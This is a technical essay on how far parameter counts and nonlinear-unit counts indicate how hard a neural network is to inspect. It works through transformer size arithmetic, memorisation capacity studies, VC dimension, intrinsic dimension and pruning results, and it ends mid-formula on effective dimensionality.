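# Counting Parameters and Nonlinear Units as Measures of How Hard a Neural Network Is to Interpret

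## What is being counted, and what makes a network hard to inspect?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody specifies in advance how the trained network should reach its answers, so anyone who wants to know has to inspect it. Researchers often use the network's size to describe how hard that inspection will be. They measure size mainly by counting either parameters or nonlinear units, which are the components that do something other than linear arithmetic. Both counts are easy to obtain because the network's design fixes them before training. How well they indicate the difficulty of inspection is less clear, and depends on how the counting is done and what the inspector is trying to achieve.

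*On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition of a network as alternating linear and nonlinear steps. The linear step multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a table of weights W and adds a list of constants b, the biases, to give h = Wx + b. (Strictly, the added constant makes this map affine, but the field calls both kinds "linear".) The nonlinear step applies to h a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line, and the result goes on to the next layer. Without the nonlinear step, extra layers would add nothing, because any number of linear layers in a row is equivalent to a single linear layer. For example, feeding the output of 3x + 1 into 2x − 5 gives 6x − 3.

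A parameter is a number set by training, such as a weight or a bias. A nonlinear unit is a component whose output is not a linear function (plus a constant) of its input. The simplest common example is the ReLU, max(0, x), which passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A unit evaluation is one computation of one unit during a run. Parameters and units are part of the stored network, but unit evaluations occur only when it runs, and the same unit may be evaluated many times.

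### A small network counted in full

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small trained networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment. One of them takes in ten numbers, one at a time, and has to give the position of the second-largest. It is a recurrent network: it keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates that list by the same rule whenever a new input arrives. The hidden state here has 16 entries, which all start at zero. With x for the incoming number and h for the hidden state, each update is

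new h = ReLU(A·h + B·x)

and after the tenth update the network computes ten scores as C·h. The position with the highest score is its answer.

The network has no biases, so all its parameters are weights in the three matrices. B has 16 weights, one for each hidden entry. A has 16 × 16 = 256, connecting every hidden entry to every hidden entry, including itself. C has 16 for each of the ten scores, or 160. The total is 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 parameters. The network has 16 nonlinear units, one ReLU per hidden entry. The ten scores are linear in h, so they add none. The network computes all 16 ReLUs for each of the ten inputs, so one run takes 160 ReLU evaluations.

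A version built for 20 numbers would have the same 16 units but require 320 unit evaluations. Its parameter count would rise to 592, with all the added parameters in the ten extra rows of C.

### A transformer block counted in full

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer works on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). It holds a list of d numbers for each token, where d is the width of the network, and passes these lists through a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention part moves information between token positions and uses four d × d matrices, which hold 4d² parameters. The MLP works on each position separately. One matrix expands the d numbers to 4d, a nonlinear function acts on each of the 4d results, and a second matrix reduces them back to d. These two matrices hold 8d² parameters,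 and the 4d components between them are the MLP's neurons.

A standard block therefore has about 12d² parameters and 4d neurons. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, use the same formula for parameters and leave out biases and other small terms. For a stack of 12 blocks it gives:

| | Width 768 | Width 1,536 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the blocks | 84,934,656 | 339,738,624 | × 4 |
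| MLP neurons | 36,864 | 73,728 | × 2 |
| Parameters per neuron | 2,304 | 4,608 | × 2 |

Each weight matrix connects every input to every output, with one weight per connection, so the parameter count grows with the square of the width, while the neuron count grows in proportion to the width. Adding blocks raises both counts at the same rate. Two networks can therefore have the same value for one count and very different values for the other. For example, 48 blocks of width 768 have the same number of parameters as 12 blocks of width 1,536, but twice as many neurons.

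Networks with different numbers of neurons can also perform similarly. Kaplan and colleagues compared a network of 6 blocks and width 4,288 with one of 48 blocks and width 1,600. By the formula, these have about 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters, but roughly 103,000 and 307,000 neurons. The shallow network's loss (its error in predicting the next token) was within 3% of the deep one's.

### Choices in counting parameters

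The 85 million parameters in the table do not include the embeddings, which are the starting lists of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary and each position in the text. With the 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions that Kaplan and colleagues used, the embeddings add 39.4 million parameters at width 768. Biases and normalisation constants add about 0.1 million more. The total is 124 million, almost half as many again as the count in the table. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give the same total for GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model with these dimensions.

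Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter counts because models of different depths then fell on a single trend. With embeddings included, performance seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on size. DeepMind's later Chinchilla study counted all parameters, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. *Predictable Scale* (2025) tried both conventions and found that they predicted loss about equally well near the data used for the fit, but that the count without embeddings extrapolated better. This evidence is all about predicting loss, so it does not settle which count suits inspection. The token embedding table is an odd case for inspection because it may hold a third of the network's parameters, yet each incoming token uses only one row of it.

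A second choice is how to count weights that the network uses in more than one place. A language model's last step turns a list of d numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues list no parameters for this step because it reuses the embedding table. With a separate table, GPT-2 Small would have about 163 million parameters and do the same amount of arithmetic per token. The Universal Transformer shares far more of its weights, applying the same block weights repeatedly. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reports that it has 84 million parameters and needs 40 trillion operations, while a standard transformer has 223 million parameters and needs 11.1 trillion. The recurrent network above is a small example of the same arrangement, since it uses its 256 hidden-to-hidden weights at every step.

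Mixture-of-experts models depart from the standard ratio in the opposite direction. Instead of one MLP, such a model has many alternatives, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The Switch Transformer in the same comparison has 1.1 billion parameters but needs only 11.8 trillion operations. Developers of these models therefore publish both the total number of parameters and the number active per token. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives 1.05 trillion total parameters and 52 billion active ones, about a twentieth, and also lists a vision encoder of 1.6 billion. The model has 128 experts and uses four plus one shared expert at each step, according to news.at's report *Mistral Large 4*, which cites the company's model card.

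Even the number of active parameters depends on how embeddings are counted. For a smaller, 119-billion-parameter model, Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) gives 6 billion active parameters, or 8 billion with the embedding and output layers. Including those layers raises the active count by a third, although the extra 2 billion parameters are less than 2% of the model's total. The model card, Mistral AI's *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603*, gives 6.5 billion active parameters.

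### Choices in counting nonlinear units

The count of 36,864 for a 12-block transformer covers only MLP neurons, so it leaves out much of the network's nonlinear computation. Attention is also nonlinear. To set how much each position draws from the others, it computes a list of scores and applies the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one. Softmax has no parameters, and the number of weights it produces depends on the length of the text. GPT-2 Small has 12 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) in each of its 12 blocks. On a full context of 1,024 tokens, where each token can draw only on itself and earlier ones, those heads compute about 75.6 million softmax weights, while the MLP neurons are evaluated 37.7 million times.

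Normalisation raises a similar problem. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from the numbers at one position, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts the result by trained constants. Neighbouring linear layers can absorb every step except the division, because the divisor changes with the input. Ni and colleagues proved that layer normalisation is nonlinear. They also proved that a network three neurons wide, with only linear layers and layer normalisation, can reproduce any assignment of labels to m examples if its number of layers grows in proportion to m.

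Their simplest illustration uses four points, with (0,0) and (1,1) in one class and (0,1) and (1,0) in the other. No straight line separates the two classes. The network rotates the points by 45 degrees, flattens them onto a horizontal line just above the origin, and then moves each one inwards or outwards onto a circle around the origin, which puts the two classes at different heights. The last step divides each point by its distance from the origin, which is the nonlinear part of normalisation. A count of only ReLUs and similar functions would therefore be zero for this network.

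In trained language models, the division seems to contribute much less than the theorem allows. Baroni and colleagues replaced the standard deviation with a fixed number in every normalisation layer of the four GPT-2 models, one layer at a time, retraining briefly as they went. The loss on filtered test text ended up only 0.03 to 0.1 above that of the best model with normalisation. There is also no agreed way to count these layers. GPT-2 Small has 25 of them, which makes 25 units if each division counts as one, or 19,200 if each layer's 768 outputs are counted separately.

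Gating affects the count in most current models. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested MLPs in which each hidden unit passes one linear function of the input through a nonlinear function, then multiplies the result by a second linear function of the input. One variant, SwiGLU, is now standard in many open models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 (*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, 2026). Because a gated MLP needs three matrices instead of two, Shazeer cut the hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 per layer to keep the parameter count equal. A gated network therefore has a third fewer units than an ungated one with the same number of parameters. However, each gated unit contains both a nonlinear function and a multiplication, so one could fairly count it as one unit or two.

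Shazeer also tested the bilinear layer, which keeps the multiplication but has no activation function. It predicted missing text better than the ReLU baseline (a log-perplexity of 1.648 against 1.677, where lower is better). The layer is still nonlinear because it multiplies two functions of the input, but *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) shows that it can be written with linear operations and a three-dimensional table of numbers. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) used this to read interpretable structure directly from the weights, which they consider difficult with the usual elementwise activation functions. A bare count of nonlinear units therefore misses differences between them that affect how hard a network is to interpret.

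### Three meanings of "hard to inspect"

People who call a network hard to inspect may mean that any of three tasks is hard. One is following the computation by hand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The 432-parameter network roughly meets this standard. A run takes at most 2,880 multiplications, or eight hours of work at ten seconds each. The 12-block transformer needs about 85 million multiplications per token in its blocks, which would take some 27 years of nonstop work at the same pace. Lipton adds that simulatability may take two forms, one based on the model's total size and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. A decision tree can have an enormous number of nodes and still need only a short path from root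 to leaf for each prediction. Mixture-of-experts models also use only part of the model for each prediction, on a larger scale.

Another task is to find the mechanism behind a behaviour. Baroni and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability, the field that works on this, as typically trying to break a model into smaller components and understand their individual effects and interactions. This doesn't require reading every multiplication, but it does require being able to separate the components' effects. Their experiment with normalisation shows how much this can change while the parameter count stays the same. A common shortcut estimates how much a single attention head contributes directly to the score of the next token by treating the normalisation divisor as fixed. The estimates' average error was 49% of the true effect in the original GPT-2 Small, 58% in a control model retrained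 with its normalisation intact, and zero in the model without normalisation. Removing normalisation did not significantly improve the accuracy of attribution patching, another approximate way to trace effects through a network.

The remaining task is to predict or prove what the network will do, including on inputs that nobody has tried. A proof might show that no input within some range leads to a forbidden output. ARC works on mechanistic estimates, which are looser than proofs and deduce a figure such as the network's accuracy from its weights instead of running the network on samples. ARC holds that a good enough estimate of this kind is an explanation of the trained model, which would combine this task with the search for mechanisms. Many researchers would accept less as an explanation of a behaviour, such as an account of which components produce it, without any figure for how often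 it occurs.

A count may reflect the difficulty of one of these tasks but not another. Suppose a linear model has a million weights and no nonlinear units. Following one prediction by hand would take almost four months of continuous work at ten seconds a multiplication, about what the parameter count would suggest. But proving things about the model is easy. For example, if every input lies between −1 and 1, the largest possible output is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, plus the constant. Understanding what the weights mean is a separate task. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity.

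In a mixture-of-experts model, the relevant parameter count depends on the task. Tracing a single token through Mistral Large 4 involves 52 billion parameters, but ruling out a certain output for every possible input involves all 1.05 trillion, unless one first shows that the router never selects some of them. A patient person could work through the 432-parameter network in a day, but ARC has studied it at length and still does not fully understand it.

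## Why would the number of parameters say how much there is to explain?

Training changes only a network's parameters, so whatever the network has learned must be in their values. This is the main reason to expect that a network with more parameters has more to explain. The idea is older than large neural networks, and statisticians, learning theorists and information theorists have each made it precise for their own purposes.

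### Parameters as degrees of freedom

In statistics, each parameter fitted to data is a degree of freedom, a separate way of adjusting the model to match the data. A straight line has two, its slope and its height, and can pass exactly through any two points with different horizontal positions. A polynomial with k coefficients can do the same for any k such points. A perfect fit to k points is no evidence that the polynomial has captured a real pattern, because it could have fitted any other k such points just as well.

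Two standard formulas correct for this when statisticians compare models. Let k be the number of fitted parameters, n the number of observations, and p the probability that the model gives to the observed data when its parameters have their best-fitting values. Hirotugu Akaike's information criterion (AIC), from the early 1970s, and Gideon Schwarz's Bayesian information criterion (BIC), from 1978, are

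AIC = 2k − 2 ln p

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln p

and in both cases the model with the lower value is better. AIC is for choosing the model that will best predict new data. Fitting k parameters makes ln p higher on the data used for the fit than it would be on fresh data, by about k on average in large samples, and the term 2k corrects for this. BIC is for choosing the candidate most likely to have produced the data, and its penalty grows with the number of observations. With 1,000 observations, an extra parameter improves a model's AIC if it raises ln p by more than 1, but it improves the BIC only if it raises ln p by more than about 3.5.

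BIC's penalty can also be read as the number of bits needed to write down a model's parameters. In a well-behaved model, n observations determine each parameter to within a margin proportional to 1/√n, and writing a number to that precision takes about ½ log₂ n bits. For a million observations, that is about 10 bits per parameter, so a model with more parameters takes longer to write down.

AIC and BIC do not carry over directly to neural networks. Both derivations assume that the data determine one best value for each parameter, but swapping two neurons in a network, along with their weights, gives exactly the same function. AIC and BIC also penalise parameters for a different purpose, which is to discourage fitting noise. Fitting noise is a problem for prediction, not for interpreting the model.

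### What a class of networks can fit

Learning theorists measure the flexibility of neural networks with the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A fixed architecture that sorts inputs into two classes can produce different classifiers, depending on its parameter values. The architecture shatters a set of m inputs if, for each of the 2^m ways of labelling those inputs 0 or 1, some choice of parameters produces those labels. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters.

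A linear classifier with d inputs has d + 1 parameters, and its VC dimension is also d + 1. A line in the plane, for example, has three parameters (two weights and a constant). Lines can shatter any three points that are not in a row, but no set of four. If the four points are the corners of a square, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other.

The VC dimension of ReLU networks still depends mainly on the number of parameters, but not only on that. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) prove in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the largest VC dimension among networks with W parameters (weights and biases) and L layers lies between c·WL log(W/L) and C·WL log W, where c and C are constants. For a given number of parameters, a network with eight times as many layers can have a VC dimension roughly eight times as high. They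 also prove that the VC dimension is never more than a constant times W × U, where U is the number of nonlinear units, and that some networks reach this order of magnitude. The upper bound is also higher when most of the parameters are near the input.

The proof of the lower bound shows how a network can fit more labels than it has parameters. It uses a network that works as a lookup table, with the labels stored in n of its parameters. Each of these is a binary fraction with m digits, and each digit is the label for one input. Given an input, the first layer selects one of the n numbers, and the remaining layers extract its digits until they reach the right one. With n = 1,000 and m = 32, a network with 2,026 parameters and 418 nonlinear units can reproduce any labelling of 32,000 inputs.

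VC dimension was designed to determine how many training examples a learner needs before its performance on them reliably predicts its performance on new ones. It measures what a class of networks can fit, not how easy a particular trained network is to interpret. A network trained to reproduce 32,000 arbitrary labels has the same VC dimension as a network with the same architecture trained to always answer 0.

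### The coding argument

A simpler argument applies to any individual network. If it has k parameters stored at b bits each, the file has kb bits, so there are at most 2^(kb) different networks with that architecture. Training picks one of them, which can convey at most kb bits of information, however long the training ran and however much data it used. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) prove a matching result for memorisation in *How much do language models memorize?*. They show that the information a trained model holds about the particulars of its training data cannot exceed the model's entropy, which is at most kb bits.

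For the 432-parameter network, at 32 bits per parameter, the limit is 13,824 bits, or 1,728 bytes, enough for about 300 words of plain text. For a model with a billion parameters at the same precision, the limit is 32 billion bits, or 4 gigabytes, enough for about 670 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need five years to read them.

The limit depends on the product of k and b, so the parameter count alone does not determine it. A billion parameters at 8 bits have the same limit as 250 million at 32 bits. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) uses this product, which it calls "total model bits", to compare models that differ in both size and precision. The product also limits VC dimension, because shattering m inputs takes at least 2^m different networks, so m cannot be more than kb. The lookup table above fits more than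 one label per parameter only because its parameters have so many digits.

The strongest case for counting parameters is that the count requires no assumptions about how the network works and covers everything training could have put into it, including things nobody thought to look for.

### How much a parameter stores in practice

Trained networks store far less than the limit, but the amount they can store is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) made an early measurement of this in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a randomly chosen birth date (from 67,200 options), birth city (200), university (300), major (100) and employer (263), which amounts to about 47 bits per person. They then trained language models on biographies of these people and calculated from the models' errors how many bits each model had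 stored.

Models across a wide range of sizes, depths and widths stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. At that rate, one person's 47 bits take up about 23 parameters. With only 100 exposures per fact, the figure fell to 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits lost no knowledge, but rounding them to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.

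Allen-Zhu and Li also tested mixture-of-experts models. One with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet it stored only 1.3 times less per parameter, counting all of them, than an ordinary model. The total parameter count is therefore a better guide than the active count to how much such a model may have stored.

Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore carries 11 bits, and a sequence carries 704. If a trained model's predictions make it possible to encode a sequence in fewer bits, the difference must be information the model has stored about that sequence. They trained models on larger and larger datasets until the total information stored stopped rising.

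The total levelled off at an average of 3.5 bits per parameter for models trained at 16-bit precision and 3.8 at 32-bit precision, so doubling the precision increased storage by only 9%. The 16-bit results ranged from about 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter across networks of one to eight layers and widths of 32 to 256, a narrow range given that the largest network had about 85 times as many parameters as the smallest. These figures are lower bounds on what the networks could store, since training may not find the best way to use the parameters. If the 16-bit average held for a model with a billion parameters, the model could memorise about 440 megabytes, against a coding limit of 2 gigabytes.

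The relationship between parameter count and factual capacity is regular enough that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses factual capacity to estimate the undisclosed parameter counts of closed models.

Embeddings have to be counted for this purpose, even though leaving them out predicts loss better. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained one-layer transformers on random facts and searched for the narrowest network that could memorise them all. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, a network with 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table was enough. Those facts carry about 700,000 bits, so without the table each parameter would have to hold about 150 bits, which is impossible for numbers stored at 16 or 32 bits. The rest of the network could be this small because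 the embedding table grew with the number of facts and held 99% of the parameters. Counting all parameters, Basareh and colleagues found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger datasets, close to the figure from the invented biographies.

The constant varies with where the parameters are and how training goes. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) studied adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of an unchanged model. Adapters with about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter when attached to the model's MLP layers and 2.03 when attached to its attention layers. When all the parameters of the same small model were trained, it stored 3.95 bits per parameter.

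Low precision can widen the gap much further. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained models whose main weights could take only three values, so each of those weights could hold at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. One with 25 million parameters ended up with 9% of the knowledge stored by a 16-bit model of the same size and training. The low-precision models first learned much more and then lost it late in training, so the 1.58-bit limit wasn't the cause. Changing only how the learning rate fell over time raised the final amount 2.7-fold. The number of parameters was the same throughout, so anyone going by the count would have expected the models to store the same amount of knowledge.

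### Why size matters to a human reader

How much a network can hold does not by itself show how hard it is for people to understand. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) connect the two. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students come to understand such code. The trained network has millions of weights, and even with all of them available, nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that understanding, at least so far, has required a compact description.

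They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. No such short list is known for Go. Any small set of rules leaves out many others that would improve play, and centuries of instructional books have not covered them all. They expect networks with broad abilities to be more like Go, because much of what such a network must learn is unrelated facts. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and clowns often carry them, but no general principle would let someone work out the second fact from the first.

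They also cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. As of 2019, researchers could not readily get below about 100,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, that is 400 kilobytes, about as much text as a short novel. Lillicrap and Kording stress that even these compressed networks are not understandable in any meaningful sense, so a small size is not enough for understanding, though it may be necessary.

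Whether understanding a network requires holding all of it in mind at once depends on how its content divides up. Engineers understand programs far too long to hold in mind because they can study one module at a time and rely on a short description of what the others do. If a trained network divided into modules as cleanly, the size of its largest module would matter more than its total size. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is strongest for networks that don't divide this way, or whose modules nobody has yet found.

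Lipton uses size to challenge the belief that some types of model are inherently interpretable. His standard is whether a person can work through every calculation in a reasonable time. By that standard, a linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The hand calculations support this, since the 432-parameter network takes about a day and the linear model with a million weights takes several months. Many people also consider a linear model easier to interpret when most of its weights are zero, even though its form is the same and only the number of weights that matter has changed.

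Summarising a large linear model doesn't necessarily explain it. In an earlier KDnuggets blog post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, Lipton considers a model with a million features, as might occur in genomics, where the evidence for a prediction is spread across all of them. An explanation that lists only the few largest contributions would be easy to read but might not describe what the model does.

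"Reasonable time" is vague, but Lipton argues that the limits of human cognition keep disagreement about it within a few orders of magnitude. People might disagree about whether a model with 400 or 4,000 parameters is small enough to follow, but nobody could follow one with a billion.

### A limit on content

A network can have enough parameters to memorise its training data without doing so. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. For the prime 113, they trained on half of all possible questions, and memorising the answers as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits. Their models could store about 0.785 bits per parameter when trained on random labels, so a model with about 55,000 parameters should have had enough capacity. Yet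 models with more than enough capacity to memorise their training data often did not do so first, and learned to answer new questions as soon as they had learned the training ones. Their capacity does not show this, because a memorised table and a general method for division can occupy the same number of parameters.

The coding argument therefore gives only an upper limit on how much information training has put into a network. A billion-parameter network whose weights are all zero has a limit of 32 billion bits but contains nothing to explain. Other networks may also contain much less information than their limits allow, for instance because many of their parameters are redundant. The limit also does not apply to the work of finding out what a network does, which can take a long time even when the network is tiny.

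The limit is most useful when it is low. Someone inspecting the 432-parameter network can rule out a hidden table of 20,000 arbitrary yes-or-no answers without looking at the weights, because the table would not fit in 13,824 bits. They cannot tell from the count whether those bits encode one simple rule or hundreds of unrelated exceptions. For a billion-parameter model, the limit is so high that it rules out almost nothing an inspector would worry about.

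## When does the number of parameters mislead?

The number of parameters can overstate how much a network contains, because many different parameter values may give the same function or work equally well. The count can also understate how much a network contains, because a single parameter may have thousands of digits, and a network may use the same parameters hundreds of times in one run.

### Parameters that leave the function unchanged

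The collapse of successive linear layers into one is the simplest case. For two layers with weights W₁ and W₂ and biases b₁ and b₂, multiplying out gives

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

which is one linear layer with weights W₂W₁ and bias W₂b₁ + b₂. If every layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, ten of them in a row have 10,010,000 parameters, but a single layer with 1,001,000 parameters can compute the same function.

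Nonlinear steps prevent this, but a little of the same redundancy remains in transformers. An attention head computes a query and a key for each token, and the score for a pair of tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix M, and every key by the transpose of M's inverse, leaves all the scores unchanged. In GPT-2 Small, queries have 64 entries, so M has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, and the choice of their values makes no difference to the function. The same redundancy exists between each head's value and output matrices. Over 144 heads, this comes to about 1.18 million surplus parameters, or 1.4% of the 85 million in the blocks.

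ReLU units add another redundancy. A unit with incoming weight w, bias b and outgoing weight v contributes v·ReLU(wx + b) to the next layer. For any positive number a, ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z), so

(v/a)·ReLU(awx + ab) = v·ReLU(wx + b).

Rescaling a unit with a = 10 changes w = 3, b = 1 and v = 2 to w = 30, b = 10 and v = 0.2, but the output stays the same for every input. Each ReLU unit therefore has one surplus parameter. In ARC's 432-parameter network, rescaling could turn all 16 weights in B into 1 or −1 (provided none is zero), leaving 416 adjustable numbers and 16 signs. Reordering the 16 units doesn't reduce the number of parameters, but it gives about 21 trillion versions of the network that behave identically. Two networks that behave identically can therefore look unrelated when compared weight by weight.

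These redundancies hold for every input and account for only a small share of the parameters. Much larger redundancies appear when a network only has to do well on a particular task.

### How few numbers a task needs

In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) start with an invented problem that has 1,000 parameters. The first 100 must add up to 1, the next 100 to 2, and so on for ten groups. These are only ten conditions, so from any solution one can move in 990 independent directions and still have a solution. They call the difference, 1,000 − 990 = 10, the intrinsic dimension of the problem.

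Nobody can do this subtraction for a real network, so they estimate the intrinsic dimension by experiment. For a network with D parameters, they choose random starting values θ₀ and a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, and freeze both. Training adjusts only a list z of d numbers, and the network's parameters are

θ = θ₀ + Pz.

Each number in z shifts all D parameters at once, in fixed random proportions. The training is repeated with larger and larger d until the network reaches 90% of the performance of an ordinarily trained one. The method works because a large enough random slice through parameter space will usually intersect the set of solutions. In three dimensions, for example, a random line will almost certainly miss a solution set that is a line, but a random plane will almost certainly cross it.

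The results below include two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), as well as the larger ImageNet.

| Task | Type of network | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
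| The video game Pong | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| MNIST with shuffled labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| ImageNet | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | Over 500,000 |

Li and colleagues also trained 20 fully connected networks of different widths and depths on MNIST. The largest had 24.1 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, some of which may be noise. Almost all the added parameters were unnecessary for the task. With the same parameter count, the network in the shuffled-labels row needed about 750 numbers when the labels were correct and 190,000 when it had to memorise 50,000 random labels.

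A low intrinsic dimension also lowers the limit on how much information training has put into a network. A computer can regenerate θ₀ and P from two short random seeds, so storing the 199,210-parameter network takes only 750 numbers, or 24,000 bits at 32 bits each. Storing every parameter separately would take about 6.4 million bits.

The estimate of intrinsic dimension depends heavily on the standard of success. At 90% of full performance, a digit classifier can get about one image in ten wrong, and an inspector may care most about the unusual cases. When Li and colleagues required full performance, the estimates varied widely and were sometimes nearly as high as the number of parameters. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) adds that such estimates depend on the training algorithm as well as the standard of success, so they can differ from the true intrinsic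 dimension. Training in a small subspace may also take longer. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), networks for solving physics equations reached the full network's loss with only ten adjustable numbers but converged more slowly.

A short file does not make a network easier to interpret either, because each of the 199,210 weights is a random mixture of the same 750 numbers, and none of those numbers has a separate function. The intrinsic dimension also describes a network trained inside the subspace. Ordinary training could produce a solution that uses many more of the network's parameters.

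### Whether trained networks use their parameters

Pruning tests this on the trained network itself. Researchers set some of the weights to zero, usually the smallest, and check whether the network still works. Interest in pruning grew after Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis in 2019. Under this hypothesis, a large network contains a much smaller one that could have learned the task about as well if trained alone from the same starting values. In a stronger version, a large enough network with random weights already contains a subnetwork that performs well without training. *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* (Schoots, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which Ramanujan and colleagues found such subnetworks for CIFAR-10. The best of them kept about half of the random weights.

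In those experiments, the networks learned only through the choice of which weights to keep. That choice takes one bit per weight, so selecting from a million random weights can record up to a million bits. Counting only the surviving weights leaves out this information. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* recently compared pruning with training in a random subspace, using small networks and 15,000 examples. After pruning and further training of the surviving weights, the networks often reached a low loss with fewer parameters than training in a random subspace required, but that count also leaves out the information in which weights were removed.

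Further training after pruning shows how small a network could be. Schoots and colleagues wanted to know how much of the network the original solution occupied, so they left it out. They trained networks of different widths, removed the smallest 2% of each layer's weights at a time, and stopped when accuracy had fallen by 5%. If a wide network used only as many weights as the task required, the number remaining should have been the same at every width. For fully connected networks trained on MNIST, it was very different:

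| Width relative to standard | Weights | Share remaining | Weights remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,920 | 70.6% | 16,900 |
| 0.5 | 125,600 | 50.7% | 63,700 |
| 1 | 266,200 | 43.3% | 115,300 |
| 2 | 592,400 | 39.0% | 231,000 |
| 5 | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | 621,800 |

After pruning, the widest network kept 32% of its weights, which is more weights than the network of width 2 had before pruning. It would have kept about 6% if it had used only as many weights as the standard network. Residual networks (a deeper type with shortcuts between layers) trained on CIFAR-10 kept 53% to 55% of their weights at every width. Schoots and colleagues note that published pruning results for language models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters fit the same pattern.

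This doesn't contradict the finding that about 750 numbers are enough for MNIST. A task may need very few numbers even if ordinary training spreads the solution over hundreds of thousands of weights. How the solution is spread matters more to someone inspecting a trained network, so this experiment supports using parameter counts more than the low intrinsic dimensions would suggest. Even so, the parameter count grew 81-fold between the narrowest and widest fully connected networks, while the number of weights remaining grew 37-fold.

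Schoots and colleagues acknowledge that removing the smallest weights is a crude test, because some small weights may be crucial and some large ones unimportant. Rescaling adds to the problem, since it can change a ReLU unit's incoming weights from the smallest in their layer to the largest without changing what the network does. A better method might find smaller subnetworks. Schoots and colleagues suggest trying the learning coefficient from singular learning theory, which estimates a network's effective size without pruning.

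They also could not establish why wide networks use more weights. One of their hypotheses is that each unit in a wide network has a narrower function. If so, the extra weights might make the network easier to interpret, but they conclude that the evidence so far is too weak to tell.

### Directions the data leave open

Another way to look for surplus parameters is to change them slightly and see whether the loss changes. Around a trained network's parameter values, the loss curves steeply upwards in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, records this curvature, and its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, apply a measure that David MacKay used for neural networks in 1992, the effective dimensionality:

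N = λ₁/(λ₁ + z) + λ₂/(λ₂ + z) + …

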